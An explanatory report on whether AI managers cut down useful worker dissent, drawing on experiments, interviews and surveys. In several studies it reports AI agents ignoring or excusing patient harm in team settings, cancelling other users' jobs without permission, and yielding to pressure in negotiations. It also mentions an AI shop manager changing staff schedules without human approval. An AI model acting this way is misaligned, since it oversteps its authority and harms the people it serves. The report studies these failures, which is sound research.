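These trials show that letting workers speak up can help a firm keep them, which is a separate benefit from correcting the firm's plans. Tamme and Levin, who have proposed a trial of AI listening, suggest that software could collect information better than a human manager but make people feel less heard. If so, an organization could receive more suggestions but lose some of the loyalty that comes from having a person listen.

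### Which disagreements an organization would miss

An organization would probably be worse off without warnings from people who know something specific about the work, such as the clerk's news about the dairy. It would lose much less without recurring arguments about who takes the early shift or whose opinion counts most. The value of debates about goals, such as whether full shelves matter more than short lines, is harder to judge because so few field studies have measured the quality of the resulting decisions.

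*The Myth of Productive Conflict*, UIC Business' summary of a meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, advises managers to encourage open communication and psychological safety instead of relying on conflict. This advice fits the research on employees speaking up, although the meta-analysis didn't test either remedy. It also implies that an AI manager could reduce conflict without doing harm, as long as staff could still report problems and someone acted on the reports.

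In practice, it may be hard to lose conflict without also losing useful warnings. The clerk's warning and the late riser's complaint are both objections to Tuesday's schedule, so a system that makes objecting slower or riskier will discourage both. Useful warnings can also turn into conflict when nobody acts on them. If the schedule still has two people on Tuesday after the clerk has explained the problem three times, he may start arguing with whoever is nearest, and a survey would then record his warning about the delivery as friction.

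To check whether it is losing useful warnings, a firm could record how often something an employee said led to a change, as in the record Romney and colleagues studied. If that number falls after an AI manager takes over, and the system isn't finding the same problems in some other way, the store has lost useful warnings as well as arguments about early starts.

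## Experiments that put an AI in charge

Researchers could test whether an AI manager reduces useful disagreement by giving some people an AI boss and others a human one, planting a fact that the boss's plan overlooks, and counting how many people mention it. The experiments so far each do part of this. Some measure how people react to an AI's decisions, and others ask people whether they would speak up. A third group replaces the staff with AI agents, so researchers can see from the logs which agents noticed a problem and what they did about it.

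### A pay cut that workers accepted

For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues built a factory inside the video game Minecraft. The workers were 382 players using their own accounts. In each of three ten-minute rounds, they tried to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. The manager then rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, and the worker received 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Workers had rated themselves on the same scale before they started.

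The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a player who had excelled at the task in training. The second was a rule-based AI that scored how quickly workers progressed toward the pickaxe, using principles people had defined. The third was another such player, who saw this AI's recommendation before giving a rating. The fourth was an AI trained on the ratings of crowdworkers who had watched videos of the game.

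| Source of the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' ratings of themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, if managers had agreed |

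The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, but its workers felt just as fairly treated and showed no clear loss of motivation. The AI trained on video ratings paid about 60% less, and its workers felt less fairly treated and lost some motivation.

Dong and colleagues think people react less emotionally to an AI's judgment. When the manager was human, workers rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than workers whose ratings matched. This difference was less than half as large when the manager was the rule-based AI. A worker may see a low rating as disrespect when it comes from a person but as a measurement when it comes from software. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", because workers may never feel the anger that usually restrains an employer who underpays them.

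Workers may also have found the AI's lower pay hard to notice, which would help explain why average fairness didn't fall along with pay. The rule-based AI called workers beginners only half as often as human managers did, and it saved money mainly by almost never calling anyone advanced. A player who considered herself intermediate and received 20 cents couldn't have known that a human manager might have given her 50. This can't be the whole explanation, because workers also reacted less when the AI rated them below their own estimate.

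The result for motivation is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect was −0.07 for the rule-based AI (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 for the harsher AI (−0.26 to −0.01). These intervals overlap too much to show that the two AIs affected motivation differently.

Workers in the factory could not object to a rating. The researchers turned off the chat between workers and human managers to keep the conditions comparable, and workers couldn't talk to one another either. The experiment therefore measured how strongly people reacted, but not how many would have complained. If people object mainly when they are angry, a calmer workforce will object less, and some of the objections it doesn't raise would have been correct. For example, an AI that scores pace could underrate a player who starts slowly because he is gathering materials for later, and only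 the player could explain that.

### What people say they would tell an AI boss

In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked people directly about speaking up. In the first of their three studies, 186 people in China imagined working in a factory, driving for a platform and selling products. Their boss, who controlled their tasks, appraisals and pay, was either a person or an AI system. In the factory scenario, the worker thought the boss's work process was unclear and inefficient. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants' average willingness to say so was 7.13 with the AI boss and 6.70 with the human one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

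The second study, with 198 people, compared two kinds of problem. One was a boss dividing work unevenly, which is the kind of coordination decision AI managers make. People were more willing to speak up about this to the AI (an average of 7.15) than to the human (6.26). When the problem was quarreling among colleagues, the averages were 6.96 for the AI and 6.63 for the human, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study gives some evidence that the preference for the AI is weaker on emotional matters, but less evidence that it disappears.

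In the third study, 453 people considered an investment plan that might disappoint clients. The gap in willingness was smaller, with scores of 7.26 for the AI and 6.96 for the human. People also expected to feel safer with the AI (7.11 against 6.59) and rated it as fairer (7.53 against 7.05). Greater safety statistically accounted for the difference in willingness, and fairness mattered because people felt safer with a boss they considered fair. This supports the idea that people find it easier to criticize software because it has no pride to hurt.

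The scenarios gave the AI some advantages that real systems may lack. In all three studies, the boss asked for comments, which a program that just sends out shifts doesn't do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why other researchers have found lower psychological safety under AI bosses, since workers in those settings mostly received commands. The first study also described Leaoid as highly capable at reasoning and conversation, but said only that Chen Ming had three years of experience. In the third study, both bosses had the same description and the gap narrowed from 0.43 to 0.30, although the scenario had also changed.

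In the second and third studies, the researchers also adjusted for how well participants thought the boss could handle their comments. This is a reasonable way to isolate the fear of speaking up, but it leaves out people who would keep quiet because they expect the boss to ignore them.

A larger problem is that people often say they would object and then don't. On average, participants rated themselves about 7 out of 9 on objecting to either kind of boss. Yet in the trial by Adhvaryu and his coauthors, only 5% of workers with an anonymous way to contact their employer said they had ever used it. Someone who imagines objecting doesn't have to find the right words, take the time to write them down, or keep working under the same boss afterward. If people overstate their willingness to object equally for both kinds of boss, the AI would still receive more objections. But most people know from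 experience how human bosses react, and few have that experience with AI bosses, so their predictions about the AI may be less accurate.

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 people, in which participants were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The difference held in the fourth experiment, which attached incentives to the decision. Participants complied less with the AI partly because they attributed less of a mind to it. The size of the difference varied with their age and general tendency to comply without dissent.

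So the calm workers in Minecraft don't show that people under an AI become generally obedient. Both results make sense if people take an AI less personally, so that its low ratings hurt less and they feel less moral obligation to follow its orders. But refusing an order, like other overrides, can leave a bad instruction in place for the next shift. The clerk's case is also harder than an unethical order, because a plan for two people on a Tuesday looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't heard about the dairy delivery.

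### An AI that has all the facts, and one that has some

If an AI can find the facts that people fail to share, losing some objections may matter less. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI on the pilot-hiring task that Schulz-Hardt and his coauthors had used with human groups. The researchers put 215 students into 81 teams, which had up to half an hour to choose among four candidates. Some teams could consult a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's. Alex was a teammate without authority, so the experiment tests how people use an AI's information rather than how they respond to an AI boss.

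In one version, Alex had all the facts that the three human members held between them. In another, Alex replaced the third member and had only that person's fact sheet. The students knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

| | Three people, no AI | Three people and an AI with all the facts | Two people and an AI with one person's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
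| Facts known to everyone that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Privately held facts that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | n/a | 79% | 41% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Teams with the fully informed AI chose correctly more than twice as often as the human teams, but the researchers had entered all the facts in advance, so the AI didn't gather them from anyone. In the grocery store, this would be like connecting the supplier's calendar to the scheduling program. Alex also recommended the right candidate in this version, so some teams may have succeeded by taking its advice without weighing the facts. Of the 22 teams that received its full list of facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the other six, but the teams that asked for the list may already have been more careful.

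When Alex had only one person's share of the facts, it recommended a wrong candidate. Its teammates trusted it less than members of the other teams did, and each questioned its answers more than twice as often. They also spent longer discussing facts that only Alex held than facts that only one human held, but none of this attention helped. More than half of these teams rejected Alex's advice, but most then returned to a candidate whom at least one member had preferred from the start. All eight teams that chose the best candidate included someone who had favored that candidate before the discussion.

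Zercher and colleagues think the difference arose because people trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it. Someone in the group could confirm each thing Alex said when it had everyone's facts, but nobody could when Alex was the only source of a fact, and the students then became suspicious of everything it told them. Staff may be similarly suspicious of an AI manager when they can't check its reason for a schedule, even if the reason is good.

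Of these experiments, the videotaped discussions come closest to a count of people's objections to an AI. The students objected freely, perhaps because Alex couldn't punish them. But doubting the AI helped them only to reject a bad recommendation. To find a better one, they had to combine Alex's facts with their own, which neither the students nor the chatbot did well.

### When the staff are AI agents

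Companies increasingly have one AI agent divide a project among others. Such teams can show whether problems go unreported even when nobody fears for their job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the basic team, a project manager agent split the work into eight parts and handed each to a coding agent. The coders could see the shared files but couldn't message one another.

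In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated, so the agents had to favor either lives or the budget.

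The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a firm can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from how well one agent behaves alone.

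Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had another AI model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed harm ignored it, made excuses for it or treated it as another agent's job.

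The researchers then changed the teams. The table shows the average gain over the basic team in the sepsis task, and the share of that gain statistically explained by changes in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change | Gain in cases caught | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all the work | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
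| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| One coder leads on safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the complete program and could change any file. By contrast, the written specification seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the work, but it didn't lead them to test more or notice more harm. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for one model on the news recommender. The explanation is also weaker for the news recommender, where testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

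The remedies that failed are just as relevant to a workplace. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasized safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, and neither did requiring coders to report any safety concern to the project manager. That requirement resembles an employer's instruction to speak up, but a coder who has never run the complete program has no concern to report.

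An AI manager could cause the same problem among human staff by dividing the work so finely that nobody sees the whole. A clerk whose app shows only the next shelf to fill may never learn that two people are unloading a delivery meant for three. People differ from these agents in many ways, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. But the experiment shows that a team can fail to raise a serious problem even when fear, rank and hurt feelings play no part.

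### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in those teams shared a goal, whereas employees often want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each acted for a different user while drawing on a shared resource, and compared them with a single coordinator that received every user's request. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the coordinator generally did better, which is some of the best evidence for AI coordination.

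In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another and 7% for separate agents that could not. Many agents in large groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16 agents.

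Adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams at every size. In groups of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator. Some GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with these changes usually scored higher than similar runs without them, so a good overall score can hide the fact that some users would have had reason to complain.

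The clinic setting resembles a hidden profile. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and the agents had to schedule them in time and rebook the routine patients they displaced. In some scenarios each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, while in others the facts arrived over two to five calls. The table shows how often the agents arranged both the urgent and the routine appointment.

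| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: separate agents | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

For three of the five models, separate agents did nearly as well as the coordinator except when the facts were scattered. But getting the facts to the right agent wasn't always enough. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts had arrived in pieces, some agent had all the facts by the end. In 57% of these cases, the agent handling the patient already had them when it took its last action. Many of these agents booked a later day rather than displace a routine patient. Telling agents to book urgent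 patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

In a third setting, groups ordered food or booked trips through their agents, and one user made a specific request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. In at least 94% of runs that ended in an order or booking, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent could see the message in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. It honored the request 56% to 68% of the time when it could see the message, compared with 19% to 36% when it couldn't.

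Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that no agent could check out while it had unread messages. With Opus 5, the agents honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without any change. Lead agents had worked well with the computing budget, but giving one sole control of checkout hardly helped (47%), because the problem was that agents decided too early. A rule like the one about unread messages would keep the grocery store's scheduling program from publishing shifts until it had processed every comment about them.

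The coordinator's success still depends on the unusual advantage of automatically receiving every user's request, and the users in these scenarios told their agents what they needed. An AI manager has the same advantage only if its staff tell it what they need.

### Asking for facts and giving in to pressure

An AI manager that takes objections also has to judge them. When the scheduling agent asks everyone about Tuesday, it has to get the dairy news from a clerk who doesn't realize it matters, and hold firm when the late riser complains for the fifth time. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested both skills in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, although they treated the AI as a colleague rather than a boss.

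The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In each test, a teammate who follows a script creates a problem, such as holding back a key fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts, so a failure reflects how it worked with others. The best of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at a high reasoning setting, scored 82.2 out of 100.

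Some of the tasks are hidden profiles, including ones adapted from HiddenBench, an earlier set of group decision tasks for language models. In the tests of sharing and seeking information, a teammate holds the decisive fact without seeing its importance, and the model has to keep asking until the teammate reveals it. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while the models that anyone can download passed 30%. Human groups usually solve far fewer hidden profiles, but they had to overcome their own mistaken preferences and deal with unscripted colleagues, so the comparison isn't fair to them. The result shows that the best current models can get a fact from someone who is willing to answer. Alex didn't do this for its team.

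The flagship models did less well in another set of tests, where a teammate with a key fact became upset and withdrew. They passed only 45% of these. In one task, the team had to work out who caused a car crash. Every flagship model chose the right driver when its teammates cooperated, but when one teammate went quiet, the tested models as a whole chose correctly in only 20% of runs. When models failed to get a fact or bring back a withdrawn colleague, they usually hadn't shown any sign of noticing the problem.

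Disputes over resources showed the opposite pattern, with models seeing the problem but giving way. The model had to divide resources so that both sides together gained as much as possible. The flagship models found the best division every time when they worked alone, and 84% of the time with a reasonable partner. When the partner pressed for a different split and threatened to walk away, the models reached the best deal in only 14% of tests. They had asked about the partner's needs in 99% of runs, but accepted the worse split in 81%.

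In one negotiation over camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points to the two groups together. The other group's leader wanted the water and firewood for a sick grandfather and threatened to leave, and the model settled for a split worth 37. The loss was usually about this small, and deals averaged 95% of the best total. People aren't obviously better at this, since only one of the 13 human pairs behind some of these tasks had found the best deal. More careful reasoning didn't make the models firmer, and at a higher reasoning setting Opus 5.5 gave in more often, in 96% of runs instead of 90%.

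This finding weakens the argument that software applies the same rule to everyone. If a language-model agent responds to complaints as these models did, the most persistent person may get the best shifts. The models were firmer when someone could get hurt, and the flagship models refused unsafe shortcuts in at least 93% of tests.

The models also often dropped their objections. Across all 18 models, a model gave in during a dispute and failed the task in 965 runs, and in 86% of those runs it had pushed back at least once. Counting objections alone would have made these teams look healthy. An experiment with people that counted only who spoke up would also miss whether they stuck to their point when the boss, human or AI, disagreed.

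## Interviews and surveys in workplaces managed by algorithms

People who work under an AI manager can describe what happens to objections when pay and future shifts are at stake. Most of the workers researchers have interviewed or surveyed deliver food or drive passengers for platforms that treat them as independent contractors. Far fewer work in places like the grocery store, where a supervisor works alongside the software.

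### The choice that needs defending

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee and colleagues visited 16 US workers at their workplaces, watched them use their AI systems and interviewed each for about an hour and a half. Only five worked under a system that the researchers classed as a manager. Software directed the work of three of them, a supply-chain analyst and two crew members at chain outlets. The other two, a recruiting director and a marketing manager, received recommendations that their organizations expected them to start from.

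These workers had to justify departing from the system but not following it. The recruiting director said anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team, so "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". One crew member said someone came in weekly to check whether staff were following the system. The other said his colleagues complied for a while after a check and then went back to doing what they preferred. In his workplace, the checks seem to have led staff to override the system quietly rather than discuss it.

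The doctors in the study also used AI, but questioning and overriding it was a normal part of their job. This difference may come from doctors having more standing than crew members, rather than from how their employers set up the software. The interviews can't separate the two explanations because AI had the same role for nearly everyone in each kind of job.

Having to justify a departure from the AI's recommendation can be useful if, as in Dessein's model, it discourages only weak objections. The clerk could justify scheduling a third person on Tuesday with one sentence about the dairy delivery. But an experienced recruiter may be right to doubt a candidate the AI recommended without being able to say why, and nobody has to give reasons for accepting that candidate.

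The supply-chain analyst gave the best argument for following the system. Some colleagues did things their own way instead, and he said they needed to know that "it breaks everything for everyone else". Lee and colleagues think managers see how tasks depend on one another, while staff mostly see their own. If the cashier stays at a busy register instead of unloading the dairy truck as scheduled, she helps the customers in front of her but leaves the clerk alone at the loading dock.

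The analyst's argument applies to overrides, but much less to objections. If the cashier objects on Thursday, the supervisor can still change everyone's schedule together, but on Tuesday morning she can disagree only by disrupting the plan. An employer that makes it hard to object in advance may therefore get more of the overrides the analyst complained about.

### Objections to a pattern

Workers also wanted to challenge decisions the system made repeatedly. One crew member asked why a colleague was "always, always at the bar". He guessed the software put the fastest or best person there, but he had no way to check.

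A single assignment can't reveal such a pattern. If software assigned three people to three stations at random each day, whoever worked at the bar on the first day would have a 1 in 81 chance of also working there on the next four. After five days of this, the others would have good reason to suspect a rule. An explanation of each day's assignment might still not settle the matter, because the software could correctly report every morning that this colleague was the fastest at the bar, while nobody else got the practice needed to catch up.

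To challenge a pattern like this, workers need to see the criteria, the data behind them and the assignments over time. They may also need one another's records, since each person normally sees only their own shifts. A comment box for a single shift is poorly suited to raising a problem that spans many shifts.

Bank staff in the study described a similar problem with automated loan decisions. Two branch managers said the system missed the circumstances behind some bankruptcies, such as a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, and gave them little opportunity to add this information. If the managers were right, the system would keep making the same mistake with similar customers. But the interviews don't show whether those customers would have repaid their loans.

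### Fewer chances to compare notes

The crew member who asked about the bar also missed his connections with managers and coworkers, because there was "so much less interaction". Lee and colleagues argue that this contact had let staff ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how the workplace ran. The evidence that contact declined is weak, because it comes from a few people's recollections and nobody counted conversations before and after the software arrived.

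The remaining conversations may also accomplish less. Lee and colleagues cite research by Özdemir and coauthors on frontline supervisors who must answer for algorithmic decisions they can neither fully understand nor contest. The clerk may still be able to talk to a supervisor, who can sympathize but not change the decision.

*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) describes similar isolation in call centers. In 2022 and early 2023, the researchers interviewed 22 workers in the UK, at the telecommunications company BT and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. Software timed calls and breaks, and managers compiled league tables from the figures. One worker in Greece said the rankings made everyone perform for themselves. Another said he didn't really know what his colleagues disliked about the work, which also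 made it harder to organize.

Workers who can't compare experiences with each other may blame themselves for a problem the system caused. For *Silenced by design*, Erbil and Özbilgin interviewed 41 gig workers in Turkey, including couriers, drivers and online freelancers. One 19-year-old courier earned 20% less in a week despite working the same hours. At first he thought he must have been inefficient, because he had come to see the algorithm as objective. If he had learned that ten other couriers' pay had also fallen, he would have had a reason to question the system.

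### What happened to complaints

Platform workers usually had some way to send a message but rarely reached anyone who could change a decision. For *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* (2026), Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed 32 food couriers, 22 in Ireland and five each in the UK and the Netherlands. The table compares their accounts with those from Turkey and the call centers.

| Study | Ways to object that workers described | What they said happened |
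|---|---|---|
| Duggan and colleagues | Chat in the app; a way to report slow restaurants | Automatic replies; penalties remained |
| Erbil and Özbilgin | Messages in the app; help pages with prewritten answers | Automated warnings or no reply |
| Dencik and colleagues | Talking to supervisors and managers | Some managers didn't listen, and new systems added pressure |

One courier's app froze during a delivery, so he couldn't mark it as complete, and the platform docked his pay for lateness. He complained through the chat and received an automatic message. Another courier waited more than 20 minutes at a restaurant, the customer complained that the food was cold, and the app immediately lowered his punctuality rating. A third courier said that reporting a slow restaurant only notified its staff, while she was still standing there waiting for the order.

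In Turkey, a courier tried to respond to a customer who had falsely accused him of being rude, and received an automated message that his account now had a warning. A taxi driver spent an hour trying to reach someone at the platform about a phone that a passenger had left in his car. The driver wasn't objecting to anything, so a system that shuts out complaints can also shut out ordinary, useful information.

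Call-center staff could talk to a person, but this didn't guarantee a better result. A worker in Greece said that staff knew how to improve performance, but management ignored their concerns and introduced new rules and systems to shorten calls. At BT, an adviser said that some cases required background checks before she phoned the customer. A new system allowed managers to ask why she hadn't called sooner.

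Workers gave different reasons for keeping quiet. A courier interviewed by Duggan and colleagues said he used to complain all the time, but "Now I don't bother", because nothing changed. A driver in Turkey said he would never dare to complain about a low fee. The platform had once suspended his account for two days over "suspicious activity" that it never explained. An anonymous channel might help the driver, but the courier would need to see that somebody acts on complaints.

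### The software or the boss

Duggan and colleagues argue that the design of the apps enforces silence, and that this may be a deliberate strategy. The couriers' accounts are good evidence that complaints went unanswered, but the couriers couldn't know why the platforms had designed the apps that way. A company might automate its replies to suppress dissent or to avoid paying people to answer messages, and the courier whose app froze would get no answer in either case.

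Call-center workers often blamed managers and the company's business model more than the technology. Some at BT said that the same monitoring could be tolerable under a lenient manager and oppressive under a micromanager. One BT supervisor said that directors' priorities changed every month and that the pressure was passed down. If these accounts are right, managers at two call centers with the same software could hear very different amounts of dissent.

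BT's managers also tried to improve morale with activities such as three-legged races around the office car park. An employee with 42 years at the company said this didn't make up for poor systems and working conditions. But the researchers found some interviewees through union contacts, and many of those at BT were union members. Union members may be more inclined than their colleagues to describe problems as conflicts with management.

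Workers in Turkey had reasons to keep quiet before the platforms arrived. Fewer than 14% belong to a union, a union must represent at least 1% of its sector's workforce to bargain collectively, and the authorities regularly suspend strikes. Erbil and Özbilgin argue that the platforms reinforced workers' reluctance to complain.

Working under an app can also be an improvement. A courier who had left a textile workshop recalled long hours, poor pay and a supervisor who was "always standing over us". He found delivery work better in some ways, although he had nobody to ask about a drop in his score. The workshop supervisor had been easy to find but may not have welcomed objections.

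None of these interview studies compared the workers with similar people doing the same job under a human manager, so they show how complaints can fail but can't show that AI management made failure more common. They also tend to miss people who have already quit, some of whom may have left because nobody answered their complaints.

### Surveys that disagree about control

Surveys can measure whether people speak up less where software controls more of their work. *Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) reports a survey of 351 employees at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Employees rated how far software directed their methods, scheduled their work, monitored them and gave them feedback. Two weeks later, they rated how responsible they felt for improving things at work. After another two weeks, their direct supervisors rated how often each employee made suggestions.

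These workers had meetings, feedback procedures and suggestion boxes, so the survey tests more than the effect of having no way to speak up. The table shows the correlations. The last column, calculated from the published correlations, estimates each function's link with speaking up after accounting for the other three.

| What the software does | Correlation with feeling responsible for improvement | Correlation with speaking up | Link with speaking up, all four together |
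|---|---|---|---|
| Directs how people work | −0.68 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| Schedules their work | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| Monitors them | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Gives them feedback | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.15 |

People whose work the software directed, scheduled or monitored more closely spoke up less, while those who received more feedback from it spoke up more. Directing, scheduling and monitoring tend to occur together, so each one's separate link to speaking up is much weaker than its simple correlation. For scheduling, the clearest example of a coordination decision, the link is about two-thirds weaker.

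The researchers think people speak up less because close direction makes improvement seem like somebody else's job. The correlation between feeling responsible and speaking up was 0.44. This explanation doesn't depend on fear, since the clerk might feel safe mentioning the dairy delivery and still assume that the schedule is left to the software.

The effects also seemed to depend on personality. The estimated effect of scheduling on speaking up, through felt responsibility, was −0.22 for people who believed that outside forces largely determine what happens at work, and −0.14 for those who believed their own actions do. The estimated effect of feedback was positive and larger in the second group, at about 0.18 compared with about 0.10 in the first.

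A simpler explanation is that the sample mixed couriers with station and administrative staff, and the analysis adjusted for age, education and length of service but not for job. Couriers probably receive more direction from software than administrative staff do, and they spend much of the day away from the supervisor who rated them. They could therefore appear quieter even if the software did not affect their willingness to speak.

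The supervisors could also rate only the suggestions they noticed or remembered. Station managers handed out and collected the questionnaires, which may have made employees cautious. The paper also describes its sample inconsistently. According to the text, 8.8% of participants had doctorates, a surprising share at delivery stations, but a table note labels the same category "master's degree or above".

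In *Voice in the algorithmic era*, Liang, Zhang and Xiang (2025) surveyed 260 gig workers and found the opposite relationship for control as a whole. Workers who perceived more algorithmic control spoke up more, partly because they considered the algorithm fairer. The researchers argue that clear standards, prompt evaluations and consistent penalties can make a platform seem fair, which makes people more willing to help improve it.

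The two surveys may conflict partly because they measured different things. Liang and colleagues combined guidance, tracking and evaluation, and limits on behavior into one measure of control. Evaluation includes the kind of feedback that was associated with more suggestions at Meituan, but guidance is close to what the Meituan survey called directing, which was associated with fewer. The gig workers also rated both control and fairness themselves, so those who liked the platform in general could have given higher ratings on several questions.

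In the survey by Liang and colleagues, the link between fairness and speaking up was stronger when workers felt the platform took suggestions seriously, by acknowledging them, acting on them or passing them to someone with more authority. This fits the accounts of couriers who stopped complaining after receiving automatic replies.

Both surveys focused on constructive suggestions. A courier's angry message about docked pay might not count as one, even if it revealed that the app had frozen. The surveys also can't show whether the suggestions were correct or changed anything, so they provide evidence about how willing workers are to contribute, but not about whether the company gets the information it needs.

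### Where the objections go

Workers who stop objecting to the system often express their disagreement elsewhere. Couriers interviewed by Duggan and colleagues used group chats to share problems and advice. One was comforted to see that others had the same difficulties, although he said his group wasn't very active. Another said couriers warned one another about restaurants that treated them badly and then avoided orders from those places.

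In Turkey, a taxi driver said the company's app served the company and its customers, and called WhatsApp the drivers' "real app". His WhatsApp group warned members about police checks and about passengers who canceled at the last minute and left bad ratings. A food courier's Telegram group kept a warning about a customer who falsely reported orders as missing to get refunds.

A platform would benefit from knowing about a fraudulent customer or a restaurant that delays couriers. But if couriers warn only each other, the platform learns that orders were refused but not why. It may then lower the acceptance rates of the couriers who know most about the problem.

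Such groups may be less common than the interviews suggest. Erbil and Özbilgin found many participants through referrals because people were afraid to talk openly, so their sample may have missed the most isolated workers, who would have neither an official nor a private channel.

Some people work around an instruction instead of objecting to it. Another courier in Turkey said the app sometimes chose a dangerous road with heavy traffic. He accepted the order and appeared to follow the route, but took safer side streets. This protected him, but the app could keep sending other couriers down the dangerous road.

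Other workers learn to produce the figures the system rewards. A courier in the UK told the app he had left the restaurant only when he was well on his way to the customer, which made his deliveries look faster. Suppose he waits 10 minutes for the food and rides for 15, but reports his departure 6 minutes late. The app would record 16 minutes at the restaurant and 9 on the road. If the platform used these records to set targets, it could expect the next courier to make the 15-minute trip in 9 minutes, and it might blame the restaurant for taking 6 minutes longer than it did.

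In the Greek call center, workers put heavy objects on their keyboards or moved the mouse every few minutes to appear active. These tricks add false information to the system's records, whereas silence only leaves information out. An AI manager that learns from such records could make worse plans while its performance figures improve.

Dissent can also return as collective action. Couriers for the Turkish delivery service Trendyol won a 40% pay increase after a protest in 2022, though some participants faced dismissal or lost access to the app. Low pay affects every courier, so it can unite many of them. A dangerous road or a fraudulent customer may affect only a few at a time, and is much less likely to start a protest that would bring it to the company's attention.

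## Case reports: AI-run shops, the Horizon accounts and Robodebt

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, is one of the few workplaces where reporters have followed a language model as it managed people. Its owner, Andon Labs, is a startup that tests how AI agents fail and publishes many of their mistakes. The reports show little open disagreement between Luna and its staff. In two older scandals, the British Post Office's Horizon accounts and Australia's Robodebt notices, people objected for years while the organizations discounted their objections. Neither system was an AI manager, but public inquiries have documented the harm caused by ignoring those objections.

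### What Luna controlled

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the AI manager Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, mentions changes to employees' schedules that no human approved first.

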